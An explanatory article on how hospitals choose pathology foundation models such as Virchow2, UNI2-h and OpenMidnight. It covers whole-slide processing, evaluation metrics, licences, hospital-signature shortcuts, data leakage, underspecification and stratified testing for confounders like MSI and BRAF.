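# Choosing AI models for clinical pathology when validation accuracy and robustness disagree

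## What is chosen when a hospital adopts a pathology AI model?

Computational pathology uses software to analyse digital images of tissue, most often to find cancer, grade it or predict how it will respond to treatment. Developers used to build a separate model for each task, from slides that pathologists had labelled by hand. Many now start from a foundation model, a large image model pretrained on many slides, mostly without diagnostic labels, that many tools can share. Several of these models score within a point or two of each other in validation. They differ much more in robustness, which is how stable their results stay for the same disease when the stain, scanner or hospital changes.

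A hospital that adopts a pathology AI tool gets several connected parts, only one of which is the foundation model. Tracing a single biopsy through them shows where the foundation model fits in.

### From the needle to the screen

A urologist takes a dozen needle cores from a man's prostate and puts them in formalin, which stops decay by cross-linking the proteins. A core taken on a Friday may stay there until Monday, and too short or too long a stay changes how the nuclei look and how the tissue takes up stain. The laboratory then dries the tissue out with alcohol and sets it in a block of paraffin wax. (Histologists call this step embedding, which has nothing to do with the embeddings of machine learning.)

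A technician shaves the block into sections a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. Thicker sections look darker, and a blunt blade leaves scratches. The laboratory then stains the sections with haematoxylin, which turns nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. Laboratories differ in their dye suppliers, staining times and schedules for changing the dye baths, so one hospital's slides come out purplish and another's pink.

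A scanner photographs the finished glass slide to produce a whole-slide image, a file that stores the tissue at several magnifications and often exceeds several gigabytes (Ochi, Komura and Ishikawa, 2024, *Pathology Foundation Models*). Scanners differ in lamp, lens, sensor, colour correction and compression.

No current model processes such a file whole at full resolution, so software cuts it into tiles, commonly 224 pixels wide, or about a tenth of a millimetre of tissue at 20× magnification. Someone has to choose the settings for this step too. *OpenMidnight* (Grandhi, Chihoub and colleagues, 2026) keeps a tile only if more than 60% of its pixels fall within a set range of tissue colours. A filter like that might discard tissue on a very pale slide.

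The foundation model turns each tile into an embedding, a list of numbers. Small technical choices matter even at this stage. In *Atlas 2*, Alber, Milbich and colleagues (2026) got slightly different benchmark values from the official ones for two models because they resized the images differently, though the ranking stayed the same. A smaller downstream model then converts the embeddings into a result, which the pathologist sees as a probability of cancer, a flag on the case or a coloured map over the slide. The flag depends on a threshold that the developer set, probably using slides from outside the hospital.

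A hospital signature is the set of traces that cutting, staining and scanning leave in a hospital's images. These traces remain when a model converts an image tile into numbers. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) lists laboratory procedures and scanner hardware among the non-biological features that foundation models are prone to learn.

### Pretraining without diagnoses

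Ochi and colleagues estimate that labelling a slide costs about 12 dollars of a pathologist's time, assuming it takes five minutes. At that rate, labelling the 3.1 million slides used to train Virchow2, one of the best-known foundation models, would cost about 37 million dollars. Self-supervised pretraining avoids this cost by setting the network tasks whose answers come from the images themselves.

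Grandhi and colleagues have published their whole recipe, which makes it a good one to walk through. Their model, OpenMidnight 1.1, started from DINOv2, a network that Meta had trained on ordinary images. They fed it tiles from a pool of about 25 million, cut from some 12,000 slides in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive of tumour slides and genetic data. From each tile the program makes two large crops and eight small ones, often with slightly altered colours. Two copies of the network then process them. The "teacher" receives only the large crops, while the "student" receives all ten, and its output for a crop has to match the teacher's output for a large crop of the same tile. In a second exercise the program hides parts of a crop from the student, which has to match the teacher's output at the hidden places. An optimiser adjusts the student's weights to shrink the mismatch,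 and the teacher's weights follow slowly behind:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow m\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-m)\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

where $m$ starts at 0.994 and rises to 1 over the run.

Another term in the training objective is meant to push the embeddings of different tiles apart. In the first OpenMidnight release, this term had the wrong sign, so it pulled them together. Fixing the error lowered the combined average on two benchmark suites slightly, from 0.7704 to 0.7689. The term may not matter much, since it carries a small weight, but anyone who watched only the average would hardly have noticed the bug.

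Training uses no diagnoses at any stage. The network learns whatever regularities help it match one crop to another, such as the shape of nuclei, the layout of glands and, to some degree, the stain. Most recent models follow some version of this scheme. According to the overview in *DistillPath* (2026), they are mainly vision transformers (networks that split an image into small squares and relate each square to the others), with between 22 million and more than a billion parameters.

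Developers usually keep the model "frozen" after pretraining, meaning they don't change its weights. The same tile, prepared in the same way, then gives essentially the same embedding every time, so a laboratory can compute the embeddings once, store them and train many downstream models on them. LazySlide, an open-source toolkit for slide analysis, lists embedding sizes of 1,024 numbers per tile for Phikon-v2, 1,536 for UNI2 and 2,560 for Virchow2.

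### From embeddings to a result

The simplest downstream method needs hardly any training. To classify a new tile, a program finds the labelled tiles with the closest embeddings and takes a vote among their labels. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025), a benchmark for grading prostate cancer, uses the five nearest tiles.

A linear classifier, which researchers call a linear probe when they use it to test a frozen model, multiplies each number $x_i$ in the embedding by a learned weight $w_i$, adds everything up and squeezes the sum into a probability:

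$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n+b)}}$$

For Virchow2, that means 2,560 weights and one constant $b$. A model this small can only use information that is already fairly directly available in the embedding. Benchmarks favour such models because a good score has to come mostly from the foundation model.

Both methods work on single tiles, but a hospital wants an answer for the whole slide, which has thousands of tiles. *GigaPath-Flash and GigaTIME-Flash* (Usuyama, Valanarasu et al., 2026) reports 31,469 on the largest slide in one brain-tumour collection. Averaging the tile embeddings would dilute the signal from a small tumour. Attention-based pooling instead gives each tile a learned score $s_i$ and converts the scores into weights that add up to one, $a_i = e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$. The weighted sum of the tile embeddings is the slide's embedding, and a classifier takes it as input.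 If 50 of 10,000 tiles contain tumour, they carry 0.5% of the weight in a plain average. With attention-based pooling, they carry about 67% if each scores 6 points higher than the other tiles.

Some foundation models include their own pretrained slide-level stage, and reported results conflict on whether it helps. Usuyama and colleagues found that slide-level models averaged 0.82 to 0.85 on two public tasks, against 0.73 to 0.81 for tile-level models with attention pooling. But they used one data split and one run per model, and two of the models were their own. Ochi and colleagues mention an opposite result, posted by the makers of the tile-level models UNI and CONCH, in which their models beat the slide-level Prov-GigaPath on four of five tasks.

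### Measuring the result

Suppose a downstream model reads 1,000 slides, of which 200 contain tumour (the counts are invented):

| | Tumour present | No tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the slide | 180 | 40 |
| Model does not flag it | 20 | 760 |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers, here (180 + 760)/1,000, or 94%. Sensitivity is the share of tumour slides that the model flags, 180/200 or 90%. Specificity is the share of tumour-free slides that it leaves unflagged, 760/800 or 95%. Accuracy alone can mislead, because a program that never flagged anything would reach 80% on these slides and miss every cancer. Benchmarks often also report F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and the share of flagged slides that contain tumour. Here F1 is 0.86.

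All four figures change with the threshold, but the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a random tumour slide gets a higher score than a random tumour-free one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. This makes it useful for comparing models but a poor guide to how many cancers a tool will miss. If a new scanner lowered every score by the same amount, the AUC would stay the same while sensitivity dropped.

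A validation score depends as much on where the slides come from as on the formula used to calculate it. Internal validation uses held-out data from the same hospitals that supplied the training data, and external validation uses data from hospitals that supplied none. The held-out data should also come from patients who are not in the training data. Ebbert and Della Corte cite earlier work in which performance estimates rose by up to 41% when tiles from the same patient appeared in both the training and held-out data.

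A model built on a foundation model has two sets of training data, so a hospital's slides may be new to the downstream model but included in the foundation model's pretraining data. The tables of Alber and colleagues contain a possible example. Midnight, the model that OpenMidnight replicates, was pretrained only on TCGA slides. Among the models compared, it ranks first and second on two versions of a task built from TCGA, and fourth on the overall average. Pretraining on TCGA slides might explain its higher ranks on that task, though Phikon-v2's pretraining data also included TCGA slides and it does badly on both versions.

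### The models on offer

The table lists the main models as of late 2026. Sizes and licences come mostly from LazySlide's catalogue, *Models*. *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) is the source for the training data listed for UNI2-h and CONCH. The details of Virchow2 and H-optimus-1 come from their developers, in Paige's *Virchow2* model card and Bioptimus's launch announcement respectively.

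| Model | Developer | Parameters | Pretraining data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | Paige, Microsoft Research | 632 million | 3.1 million slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering | CC BY-NC-ND 4.0, academic research only |
| UNI2-h | Mahmood Lab, Mass General Brigham | 681 million | over 350,000 slides | CC BY-NC-ND 4.0 |
| H-optimus-1 | Bioptimus | 1.1 billion | over 1 million slides from more than 800,000 patients | CC BY-NC-ND 4.0 |
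| Prov-GigaPath | Microsoft Research, Providence | 1.1 billion, plus 86 million for the slide stage | about 171,000 slides from Providence | Apache 2.0 with conditions |
| Phikon-v2 | Owkin | 303 million | about 60,000 slides from TCGA and other collections | Owkin non-commercial licence |
| CONCH | Mahmood Lab, Mass General Brigham | 395 million | 1.17 million images with captions | CC BY-NC-ND 4.0 |
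| Atlas 2 | Aignostics with Mayo Clinic, Charité and LMU Munich | 2 billion | 5.5 million slides | by agreement with Aignostics |

CC BY-NC-ND forbids commercial use and the sharing of modified versions, whereas a plain Apache 2.0 licence allows both. Second-hand lists of licences are not safe to rely on. Ebbert and Della Corte list Phikon-v2 as Apache 2.0 and commercially deployable, but the download page for Owkin's *phikon-v2* gives the licence as "other", and the catalogue lists the model as non-commercial.

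The list of available models goes out of date quickly. In 2026 Microsoft and Providence released GigaPath-Flash, a compact version of Prov-GigaPath with a 22-million-parameter tile model, under a plain Apache 2.0 license. Aignostics released RudolfV 2, pretrained on 300,000 slides, with downloadable weights. *End-to-end multimodal pathology foundation model with clinical dialogue* (Vorontsov, Shaikovski and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM2, a slide-level model that was trained on 2.3 million slides and also produces text. OpenMidnight 1.1 cost an estimated 800 dollars to train.

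OpenMidnight does surprisingly well, given that Virchow2 had about 260 times as many slides in pretraining. When Grandhi and colleagues put linear probes on frozen embeddings across 16 datasets, UNI2-h had a mean F1 of 85.7, OpenMidnight 1.1 had 85.2, Virchow2 84.7 and Prov-GigaPath 83.6. The top scores are just as close in Bioptimus's slide-level benchmark, with an average AUC of 0.856 for its own H-optimus-1, 0.851 for UNI2-h and 0.843 for Virchow2. In both cases, the testers had developed one of the models, and margins this small give a buyer very little basis for choosing.

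### Three different choices

The company developing a pathology tool, rather than the person using it, often picks the foundation model. It does so early, based on benchmarks, its own tests and the licence on offer. Aignostics (2026) offers such companies licences for Atlas 2, with regulatory documentation for use inside medical devices. The choice of foundation model settles only part of the product. Tempus, which now owns Paige, says in *Foundation models in pathology* that every clinical application needs its own validation and authorisation.

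A hospital usually buys a finished product and may never learn which foundation model it uses. Leica's online store for pathology software offers Paige PanCancer Detect, for research use only. Pharmaceutical Manufacturer's *Leica Biosystems brings Tempus pathology products to Aperio AI Store* describes it as "powered by Tempus' pathology foundation model" without saying which one, and the Virchow family alone includes several models. Sometimes the foundation model comes with the viewing software. Fujifilm is adding its own, also for research use only so far, to a platform that runs other companies' products too. A hospital can still test what it buys. University Hospital Zurich did its own evaluation before choosing a tool from PathAI (2026) that estimates the share of tumour cells in a sample before genetic sequencing. The announcement doesn't mention a foundation model. Such a buyer compares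 products by their results on its own slides and can ask the vendor what the products contain.

The third choice arises when a hospital laboratory builds its own tool. The laboratory then picks the foundation model, trains the downstream model and sets the threshold itself, and it takes on different legal duties. For example, Mayo Clinic (2026) uses versions of Atlas as frozen encoders for a classifier that predicts survival, and also uses Atlas to search its slide archive.

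A hospital also has fewer models to choose from than the benchmark tables list. The download terms of Paige's *Virchow2* prohibit its use for diagnosis, treatment and clinical support, and they define any model trained on its outputs as a derivative. Even a linear probe with 2,561 parameters, fitted on stored Virchow2 embeddings, therefore needs a separate agreement with Paige before a hospital can use it on patients' cases. GigaPath-Flash has no such restriction, but Usuyama and colleagues themselves call for broader validation, across several institutions and on prospective cases, before anyone deploys it.

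## How can a model pass validation by recognising the hospital?

Shortcut learning means learning to predict a label from a confounder, a property that correlates with the label in the data but is not what the developer wants the model to detect. Here the confounder is the hospital that a slide came from. A model can learn this shortcut only if the embeddings contain the hospital signature and the hospitals in the training data differ in how often they supply each diagnosis. If the developer splits the slides at random, the test data contain the same hospitals with the same differences, so a model that uses the shortcut scores well.

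### How the signature gets into the embeddings

The crops that a foundation model learns to match in pretraining come from the same tile, so they were stained in the same dye bath and scanned on the same scanner. A purplish tint or a slight blur can therefore help the model match them, just as the shape of the nuclei can, and the training objective doesn't separate clues about tissue from clues about the laboratory. Where the objective also pushes apart the embeddings of different tiles, the laboratory's signature helps again, because tiles from different hospitals usually differ in stain. Randomly changing the crops' colours makes tint a less reliable clue, but the signature also includes features other than colour, such as blur.

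In *Self supervised contrastive learning for digital histopathology* (2020), an early study of a related method, pretraining worked well on images that are easy to tell apart by eye. It produced noisy embeddings when the images differed only in small details, such as a few tumour cells in one corner of a tile. The study wasn't about hospitals, but its results suggest that a network may pick up a stain, which colours the whole tile, more easily than a few tumour cells.

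If a developer keeps the foundation model frozen, the hospital signature stays in its output. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, argue that later layers can only reweight what the frozen model passes on and cannot remove a confounder. That slightly overstates the problem, since a weight can be close to zero. A downstream model will make little use of a signature that doesn't help predict the labels, so a lot depends on which hospitals the labelled slides came from.

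### Two hospitals, 2,000 slides

Suppose hospital A, a cancer centre, supplies 900 slides with cancer and 100 benign ones, while hospital B supplies 100 with cancer and 900 benign (the numbers are invented). A rule that calls every slide from A cancer and every slide from B benign gives these results:

| | Cancers found | Benign slides left unflagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 90% |
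| Hospital B | 0 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 90% |
| Both | 900 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 | 90% |

The rule is 90% accurate in each hospital, and its pooled sensitivity and specificity are also 90%. Yet it misses every cancer in B and flags every benign slide in A as cancer. Its AUC is 0.90 on the pooled slides but 0.5 within each hospital, because all slides from the same hospital get the same score. If the next slides are half cancer and half benign in each hospital, accuracy drops to 50%.

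A random split doesn't reveal this problem. A developer who trains on 80% of the slides and tests on the other 400 will test on roughly 180 cancers and 20 benign slides from A, and 20 cancers and 180 benign slides from B, so the rule is again right about 90% of the time. Setting aside a third portion doesn't help either. *Unleashing the potential of AI for pathology* (Asif, Rajpoot and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which developers choose a model on one set of held-out slides and keep another set untouched for the final test. This prevents them from tuning the model to the slides they will report on. But if both sets come from the same pool, hospital and diagnosis are correlated in both.

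A model that uses the shortcut can even score higher in internal validation than one that uses only the tissue. Suppose the tissue model is right 88% of the time for every hospital and diagnosis. It scores two points lower than the rule in internal validation, but 38 points higher on the evenly split slides.

A real downstream model would probably not follow the rule outright. A linear classifier adds up evidence, and the hospital can enter the sum as a head start. Write $t$ for the appearance of the tissue and $h$ for the hospital. If the tissue's appearance depends only on the diagnosis, the most accurate classifier for these training data calculates

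$$\ln\frac{P(\text{cancer}\mid t,h)}{P(\text{benign}\mid t,h)}=\ln\frac{P(t\mid \text{cancer})}{P(t\mid \text{benign})}+\ln\frac{P(\text{cancer}\mid h)}{P(\text{benign}\mid h)}$$

and flags the slide if the result is above zero. The last term is ln 9, about 2.2, for hospital A and −2.2 for hospital B. So the classifier flags a slide from A even if its tissue is up to nine times more typical of benign slides than of cancer. It flags a slide from B only if the tissue is more than nine times more typical of cancer. In other words, a cancer in B needs 81 times as much evidence as a cancer in A.

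Relying on the hospital is reasonable as long as each hospital's proportion of cancer slides stays the same, and a pathologist at a cancer centre also expects more cancer. However, the classifier has to infer the hospital from the stain and scanner. If B switched to the same scanner and dyes as A, the head start for B's slides could swing from −2.2 towards +2.2, even if B's patients had not changed.

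### Keeping each hospital on one side of the split

*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) showed that TCGA meets both conditions for the shortcut, using slides from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer. The hospitals that contributed to TCGA treat different patient populations, and tumour stage varied between them in all six cancers. In breast cancer, ancestry, hormone receptor status and the share of patients whose disease progressed within three years also varied. The University of Chicago was the only contributor of breast cancer slides whose patients were mostly of African ancestry.

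The slides also carry a strong signature of the hospital they came from. Howard and colleagues trained neural networks to identify the hospital from the slides and got AUCs from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer to 0.998 for clear cell kidney cancer. Stain normalisation, which recolours all slides to a common standard, lowered the AUCs, but they stayed above 0.85 for every cancer. Normalisation had little effect on measures of texture. A network given clinical data instead of images had an average AUC of only 0.623, so differences between the hospitals' patients explain little of the result.

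Researchers tested this in a simulation using slides from a single hospital, the University of Pittsburgh. A network had to pick out 23 target slides, and the researchers varied how many of the 23 had an artificial stain and how many came from tumours without oestrogen receptors. The stain affected the network's performance more than receptor status did. When all the target slides had the artificial stain, the AUC was 1.00, and it was still 0.934 after conversion to greyscale.

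To find out how much such signatures inflate reported results, Howard and colleagues trained networks to predict 58 features of patients and tumours, and tested each one with two kinds of split. An ordinary three-way split ignored the hospitals, so the same hospital could supply both training and test slides. The other kind, which they call preserved-site cross-validation, put all of a hospital's slides into the same third. Assigning hospitals at random could leave one third with most of the positive cases, so they used an optimisation program to even out the labels. In essence, it minimises

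$$\sum_{f}\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{s} n_{s,c}\,x_{s,f}-\frac{N_c}{3}\Big)^2$$

where $n_{s,c}$ is the number of patients with label $c$ at hospital $s$, $N_c$ is the total with that label, and $x_{s,f}$ is 1 if hospital $s$ goes into third $f$ and 0 otherwise.

With hospitals kept apart, the AUC fell by 0.069 on average and by 0.291 at most. Of the 56 features that the networks could predict under the ordinary split, 51 got worse and 20 were no longer detectable. The size of the fall varied a lot:

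| Feature | AUC, ordinary split | AUC, hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| *ALK* gene fusion, lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| *RNF43* mutation, colorectal cancer | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| Three-year progression, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucinous type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Features with a clear basis in the tissue, such as head and neck cancer grade and lobular versus ductal breast cancer type, changed little or not at all. This fits the equation above. When the tissue provides little evidence about the answer, its term is near zero and the hospital term determines the prediction.

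The slides from Chicago allow a more direct check. Networks trained with the ordinary split wrongly assigned African ancestry to tiles from this hospital significantly more often than networks trained with the split by hospital. This would be expected if the ordinary-split networks had linked Chicago's staining to African ancestry. But the check included only 20 patients, three of whom had European ancestry.

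Some of the falls may have other causes. Splitting by hospital also discards real biological signals that occur at only one hospital, and some of the mutations are so rare that chance could move the AUC. The optimisation left clear imbalances between the thirds for seven of the 58 features, all in colorectal cancer. One third held over three-quarters of the patients with a known result for microsatellite instability, a DNA-repair defect that matters for treatment. Prediction of that defect still held up, as it had in external cohorts. A TCGA result from an ordinary split is therefore not necessarily wrong.

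Splitting the data by hospital changes the test, but the model can still learn the shortcut in training. A model trained on ten hospitals can still learn which of them send more cancers, and it will then give higher cancer scores to slides from an eleventh hospital that look like theirs. Howard and colleagues warn that a model can pass external validation and still retain biases from hospitals' staining patterns. The method also needs a fair number of hospitals. With only A and B, the developer would have to train on one and test on the other, so the result would rest on a single hospital with the opposite mix of cases.

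Howard and colleagues did this work before pathology foundation models became common, but the newer models still have the problem. Zhang and colleagues could identify the contributing hospital from the slide embeddings of CONCH and TITAN, a slide-level foundation model. Their test mixed tumour types, though, and a TCGA site code usually stands for one hospital's cases of one type of cancer, so recognising the organ would have helped. *Biased data, biased AI* found that even features from a network trained on non-medical images identified the hospital, out of more than 140, with 70% accuracy, so a network evidently needs no training in pathology to pick up the hospital's signature.

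De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, traced individual errors to the hospital. They classified each tile by its nearest labelled neighbours, so they could see which neighbours had led to a wrong answer. The breast and colon cancer datasets each had slides from five hospitals, so by chance one in five misleading neighbours would come from the tile's own hospital. All ten foundation models exceeded that rate. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same hospital.

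De Jong and colleagues also noticed that models which identify the cancer type well tend to identify the hospital well, and they ask whether the good results on cancer type depend on hospital features. They may, but a richer embedding could also improve both results by holding more information of every kind. Testing this properly requires deliberately changing the link between hospital and label, as *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) does.

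### Slides, patients and hospitals

Leakage occurs when the training data contain information about the test data that the model would not have in use. It can happen when tiles from one slide, slides from one patient, or patients from one hospital end up in both the training and test sets.

Prostate biopsies show why keeping training and test slides separate isn't enough. Suppose each of a man's twelve cores is on its own slide and the developer randomly assigns 80% of all slides to training. The chance that none of the man's other eleven slides is in the training data for a given test slide is $0.2^{11}$, or about one in 49 million. Those slides share the man's biology and usually the same laboratory processing. Zhang and colleagues cite a reanalysis of a prominent lung cancer model whose performance collapsed once no patient had slides in both the training and test data.

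PANDA-PLUS-Bench, published in December 2025, measures how much a classifier gains when its labelled examples come from the same slide as the tiles it has to classify. The classifier sorts tiles of prostate tissue into benign tissue and Gleason patterns 3, 4 and 5, which describe how far the cancer has lost normal gland structure. The distinction between patterns 3 and 4 often decides whether a man is treated or only monitored. From 546 annotated slides, Ebbert and Della Corte chose nine that each had more than 30 tiles of benign tissue, pattern 3 and pattern 4. Each slide came from a different patient, so holding out a slide also held out its patient.

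The same-slide score came from using 80% of a slide's tiles as labelled examples to classify the rest. The cross-slide score came from using labelled tiles from eight slides to classify those from the ninth.

| Model | Same-slide accuracy | Cross-slide accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HistoEncoder | 79.6% | 59.7% | 20 |
| Virchow | 71.5% | 50.8% | 21 |
| UNI2 | 71.5% | 47.6% | 24 |
| Virchow2 | 71.8% | 47.2% | 25 |
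| UNI | 76.7% | 51.9% | 25 |
| Phikon-v2 | 72.2% | 47.2% | 25 |
| Phikon | 74.6% | 47.7% | 27 |

(Ebbert and Della Corte print a gap of about 20 points for Virchow2, but their own accuracies give 25.)

The cross-slide scores are low. Going by the published tile counts, a program that always answered "pattern 4" would average 46% across the nine slides, which is within two points of four of the models' scores. Part of the gap arises because the slides differ in their mix of patterns. If a program were given only the slide's identity and always named that slide's most common pattern, it would average 55%. Recognising the slide is therefore worth about nine points without any information about glands. Slides are also easy to recognise. A classifier identified the right slide from the embeddings for 81 to 90% of tiles, against 11% by chance, and its accuracy stayed high when Ebbert and Della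 Corte removed all colour.

The rest of the gap is harder to interpret. Some of it may be biological, because one man's pattern 4 probably looks more like his own pattern 4 elsewhere on the slide than like another man's. The gap shows the same kind of shortcut at a smaller scale, on only nine slides. It doesn't measure the hospital signature, because all nine came from one hospital, Radboud in the Netherlands.

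HistoEncoder, a model pretrained only on prostate tissue, had the best cross-slide accuracy even though the slide was easiest to identify from its embeddings. An embedding can apparently carry a strong slide signature and still be the most useful one for new slides. But HistoEncoder was also the only model that used larger tiles, 512 pixels wide instead of 224, and the extra context may have helped.

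Training and test sets can share hospitals even when developers have kept their patients separate. Zhang and colleagues compared eight training sets with four test sets drawn from TCGA, all for models that answer questions about slides. In one of these collections, WSI-VQA, the training and test sets share no patients, but every hospital in the test set also appears in the training set. In another, WSI-Bench, 83% of test patients also appear in the training set.

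It is less certain how much this inflates scores. Zhang and colleagues ran one published model and found it 3 to 8 points more accurate on patients from its training data than on others. The largest gap, on questions about microscopic appearance, compares 78 slides with 14, and one more correct answer among the 14 would have removed most of it. The gaps in the other three comparisons also amount to only about two answers each, and the comparisons overlap. It is plausible that the model does better on patients from its training data, but these estimates of the difference are not reliable.

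### Equal in validation, different in use

In the two-hospital example, the model that used only tissue was right 88% of the time and lost to the shortcut, which was right 90% of the time. If both were right 90% of the time, internal validation would give no reason to prefer either. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source. The paper compares this to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations, where the data don't determine a single solution.

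They distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which the shortcut improves the score on data like the training data. The 88% model is an example, as is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Two models trained in the same way should have the same fault if the conflict is structural, but they can have different faults if the training procedure is underspecified. The outcome may then depend on an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training.

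D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's rank on the ordinary photographs poorly predicted its rank on the altered ones.

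They did the same with ten models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models' AUCs varied more on a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. The new camera's test set was smaller (287 images against 3,712), but that could not easily explain the difference. On all four familiar cameras, two of the models predicted risks that matched the actual frequencies about equally well, but on the new camera their calibration differed markedly. A new camera is a fair stand-in for a new slide scanner, though none of the experiments used pathology slides.

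An experiment in genetics is closer to the hospital problem. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that a model can use either of two as a predictor, and the data don't show which one matters. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models of eye pressure, each using a different selection of such variants. The models did about equally well on people from the mostly British population used for training. Their performance varied much more on people from other backgrounds, and the rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135. In a set of training slides, stain and diagnosis can likewise occur together so regularly that a model can predict one from the other.

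Pathology models are prone to underspecification because, as Asif and colleagues point out, datasets of enormous images often contain few independent examples. A linear probe on Virchow2 embeddings has more weights than a set of 2,000 slides has labels, so many different sets of weights can fit those labels. Developers usually add a penalty on large weights, which singles out one solution. But the penalty applies equally to weights on embedding values that reflect stain and those that reflect nuclei.

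D'Amour and colleagues changed only small parts of a procedure, whereas switching foundation models changes the pretraining slides, the network size and the embedding together. If a new seed alone can produce models that differ on an unfamiliar camera, a tie in validation between two foundation models is weak evidence that they will behave alike at a new hospital. D'Amour and colleagues recommend separating such models with stress tests, which check a specific behaviour that the ordinary score doesn't cover. For a pathology tool, that could mean scoring each hospital separately, testing the tool on slides from a scanner absent from training, or scanning the same slide twice and comparing the answers.

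## What else can a model read instead of the disease?

Changing the scanner or stain doesn't change the tissue, so a model can pass every scanner and stain test and still predict its label from something other than the intended signal. In colorectal cancer, for example, some tumours have a mutation in the *BRAF* gene, which drives cells to divide, and some have microsatellite instability (MSI), the DNA-repair defect discussed with the TCGA results. Many tumours have both. Tumours with MSI also tend to look distinctive under the microscope, often with many immune cells and pools of mucus. A model trained to detect *BRAF* mutations can therefore score well at every hospital and on every scanner by recognising MSI instead. MSI is then a biological confounder, a real property of the tumour that often accompanies the target.

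Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues looked for such confounders in more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers. Their study appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026, and the figures here come from the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*. The team compared leading machine-learning methods for predicting biomarkers, which are measurable features of a tumour, such as a mutation, that guide treatment. Overall accuracy was often high. It fell substantially when they looked only at high-grade breast cancers, for instance, or only at tumours with MSI. (Grade describes how abnormal a tumour looks.)

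MSI predictions had the same problem. They got worse within groups of colorectal cancers that shared other molecular features linked to MSI, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026). Many biomarkers tend to occur together or exclude each other, so a model trained on labels for only one of them gets little training signal for telling them apart.

Doctors need to tell MSI and BRAF mutations apart. Advanced tumours with MSI often respond to immunotherapy, while drugs that block the mutant BRAF protein make sense only if the tumour has the mutation. The Warwick team, quoted in The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'*, warns that a model can have a high overall AUC and still not be clinically useful, because confusing the two "would misguide treatment selection".

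### Testing within strata

A stratified test can reveal this kind of shortcut. The tester picks a suspected confounder, here MSI, and obtains laboratory results for MSI and *BRAF* for every patient in the test set. They run the finished model on all the patients at its usual threshold, then score it separately in each stratum, a group of patients with the same MSI status. Within a stratum, MSI can't help the model predict *BRAF*, because either all the tumours have MSI or none do.

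Suppose the test set contains 1,000 tumours (the numbers are invented):

| | Mutated tumours flagged | Unmutated tumours flagged | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSI | 144 of 160 | 36 of 40 | 74% | 50% |
| No MSI | 2 of 40 | 38 of 760 | 90.5% | 50% |
| All | 146 of 200 | 74 of 800 | 87% | 82% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing gives 50%. The model flags 90% of tumours with MSI and 5% of the others, whether or not they have a *BRAF* mutation, so within each group it is no better than chance at finding the mutation.

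Plain accuracy hides this. Overall accuracy is the average of the strata's accuracies, weighted by size, so it can't be 87% if accuracy is near 50% in both strata. The 90.5% in the larger stratum looks good only because 95% of those tumours have no mutation. A stratified test therefore needs balanced accuracy, the AUC, or both sensitivity and specificity.

The pooled AUC can mislead too, as it did in the example of the two hospitals. The mutated and unmutated tumours it compares can come from the same stratum or from different ones:

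$$\text{AUC} = w\,\text{AUC}_{\text{same}} + (1-w)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{different}}$$

where $w$ is the share of pairs from the same stratum. In the example $w$ is only 0.23. In the other 77% of pairs, MSI usually puts the two tumours in the right order, and $\text{AUC}_{\text{different}}$ is 0.91 (counting ties as half). The pooled AUC comes to 0.82 although $\text{AUC}_{\text{same}}$ is 0.5.

The Warwick team also used permutation testing. One version shuffles the *BRAF* results among patients within each stratum many times and recalculates the score each time. In the example, the shuffled results would score about as well as the real ones, which means the model's output contains no information about *BRAF* beyond MSI.

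Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?*, used TCGA data from 8,979 patients and 32 types of cancer to measure how much AUC falls when the confounder, here cancer type, is held constant. They predicted three properties from slide embeddings and compared the pooled AUC with the AUC within cancer types, on the same patients. The AUC within cancer types was lower by 0.24 for mutational burden (the number of mutations in a tumour), 0.08 for age and 0.06 for *TP53* mutations. Cancer type explained more of the variation in *TP53* status (34%) than in age (27%), yet AUC fell less for *TP53*. A strong correlation between label and confounder is a reason to make this comparison, but it doesn't predict how much AUC will fall.

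These falls may partly reflect the hospital signature, which overlaps with cancer type because different institutions contributed different cancers to TCGA. When Steiner and colleagues stratified by contributing site instead, the AUC for mutational burden fell by 0.19 to 0.24 across five foundation models.

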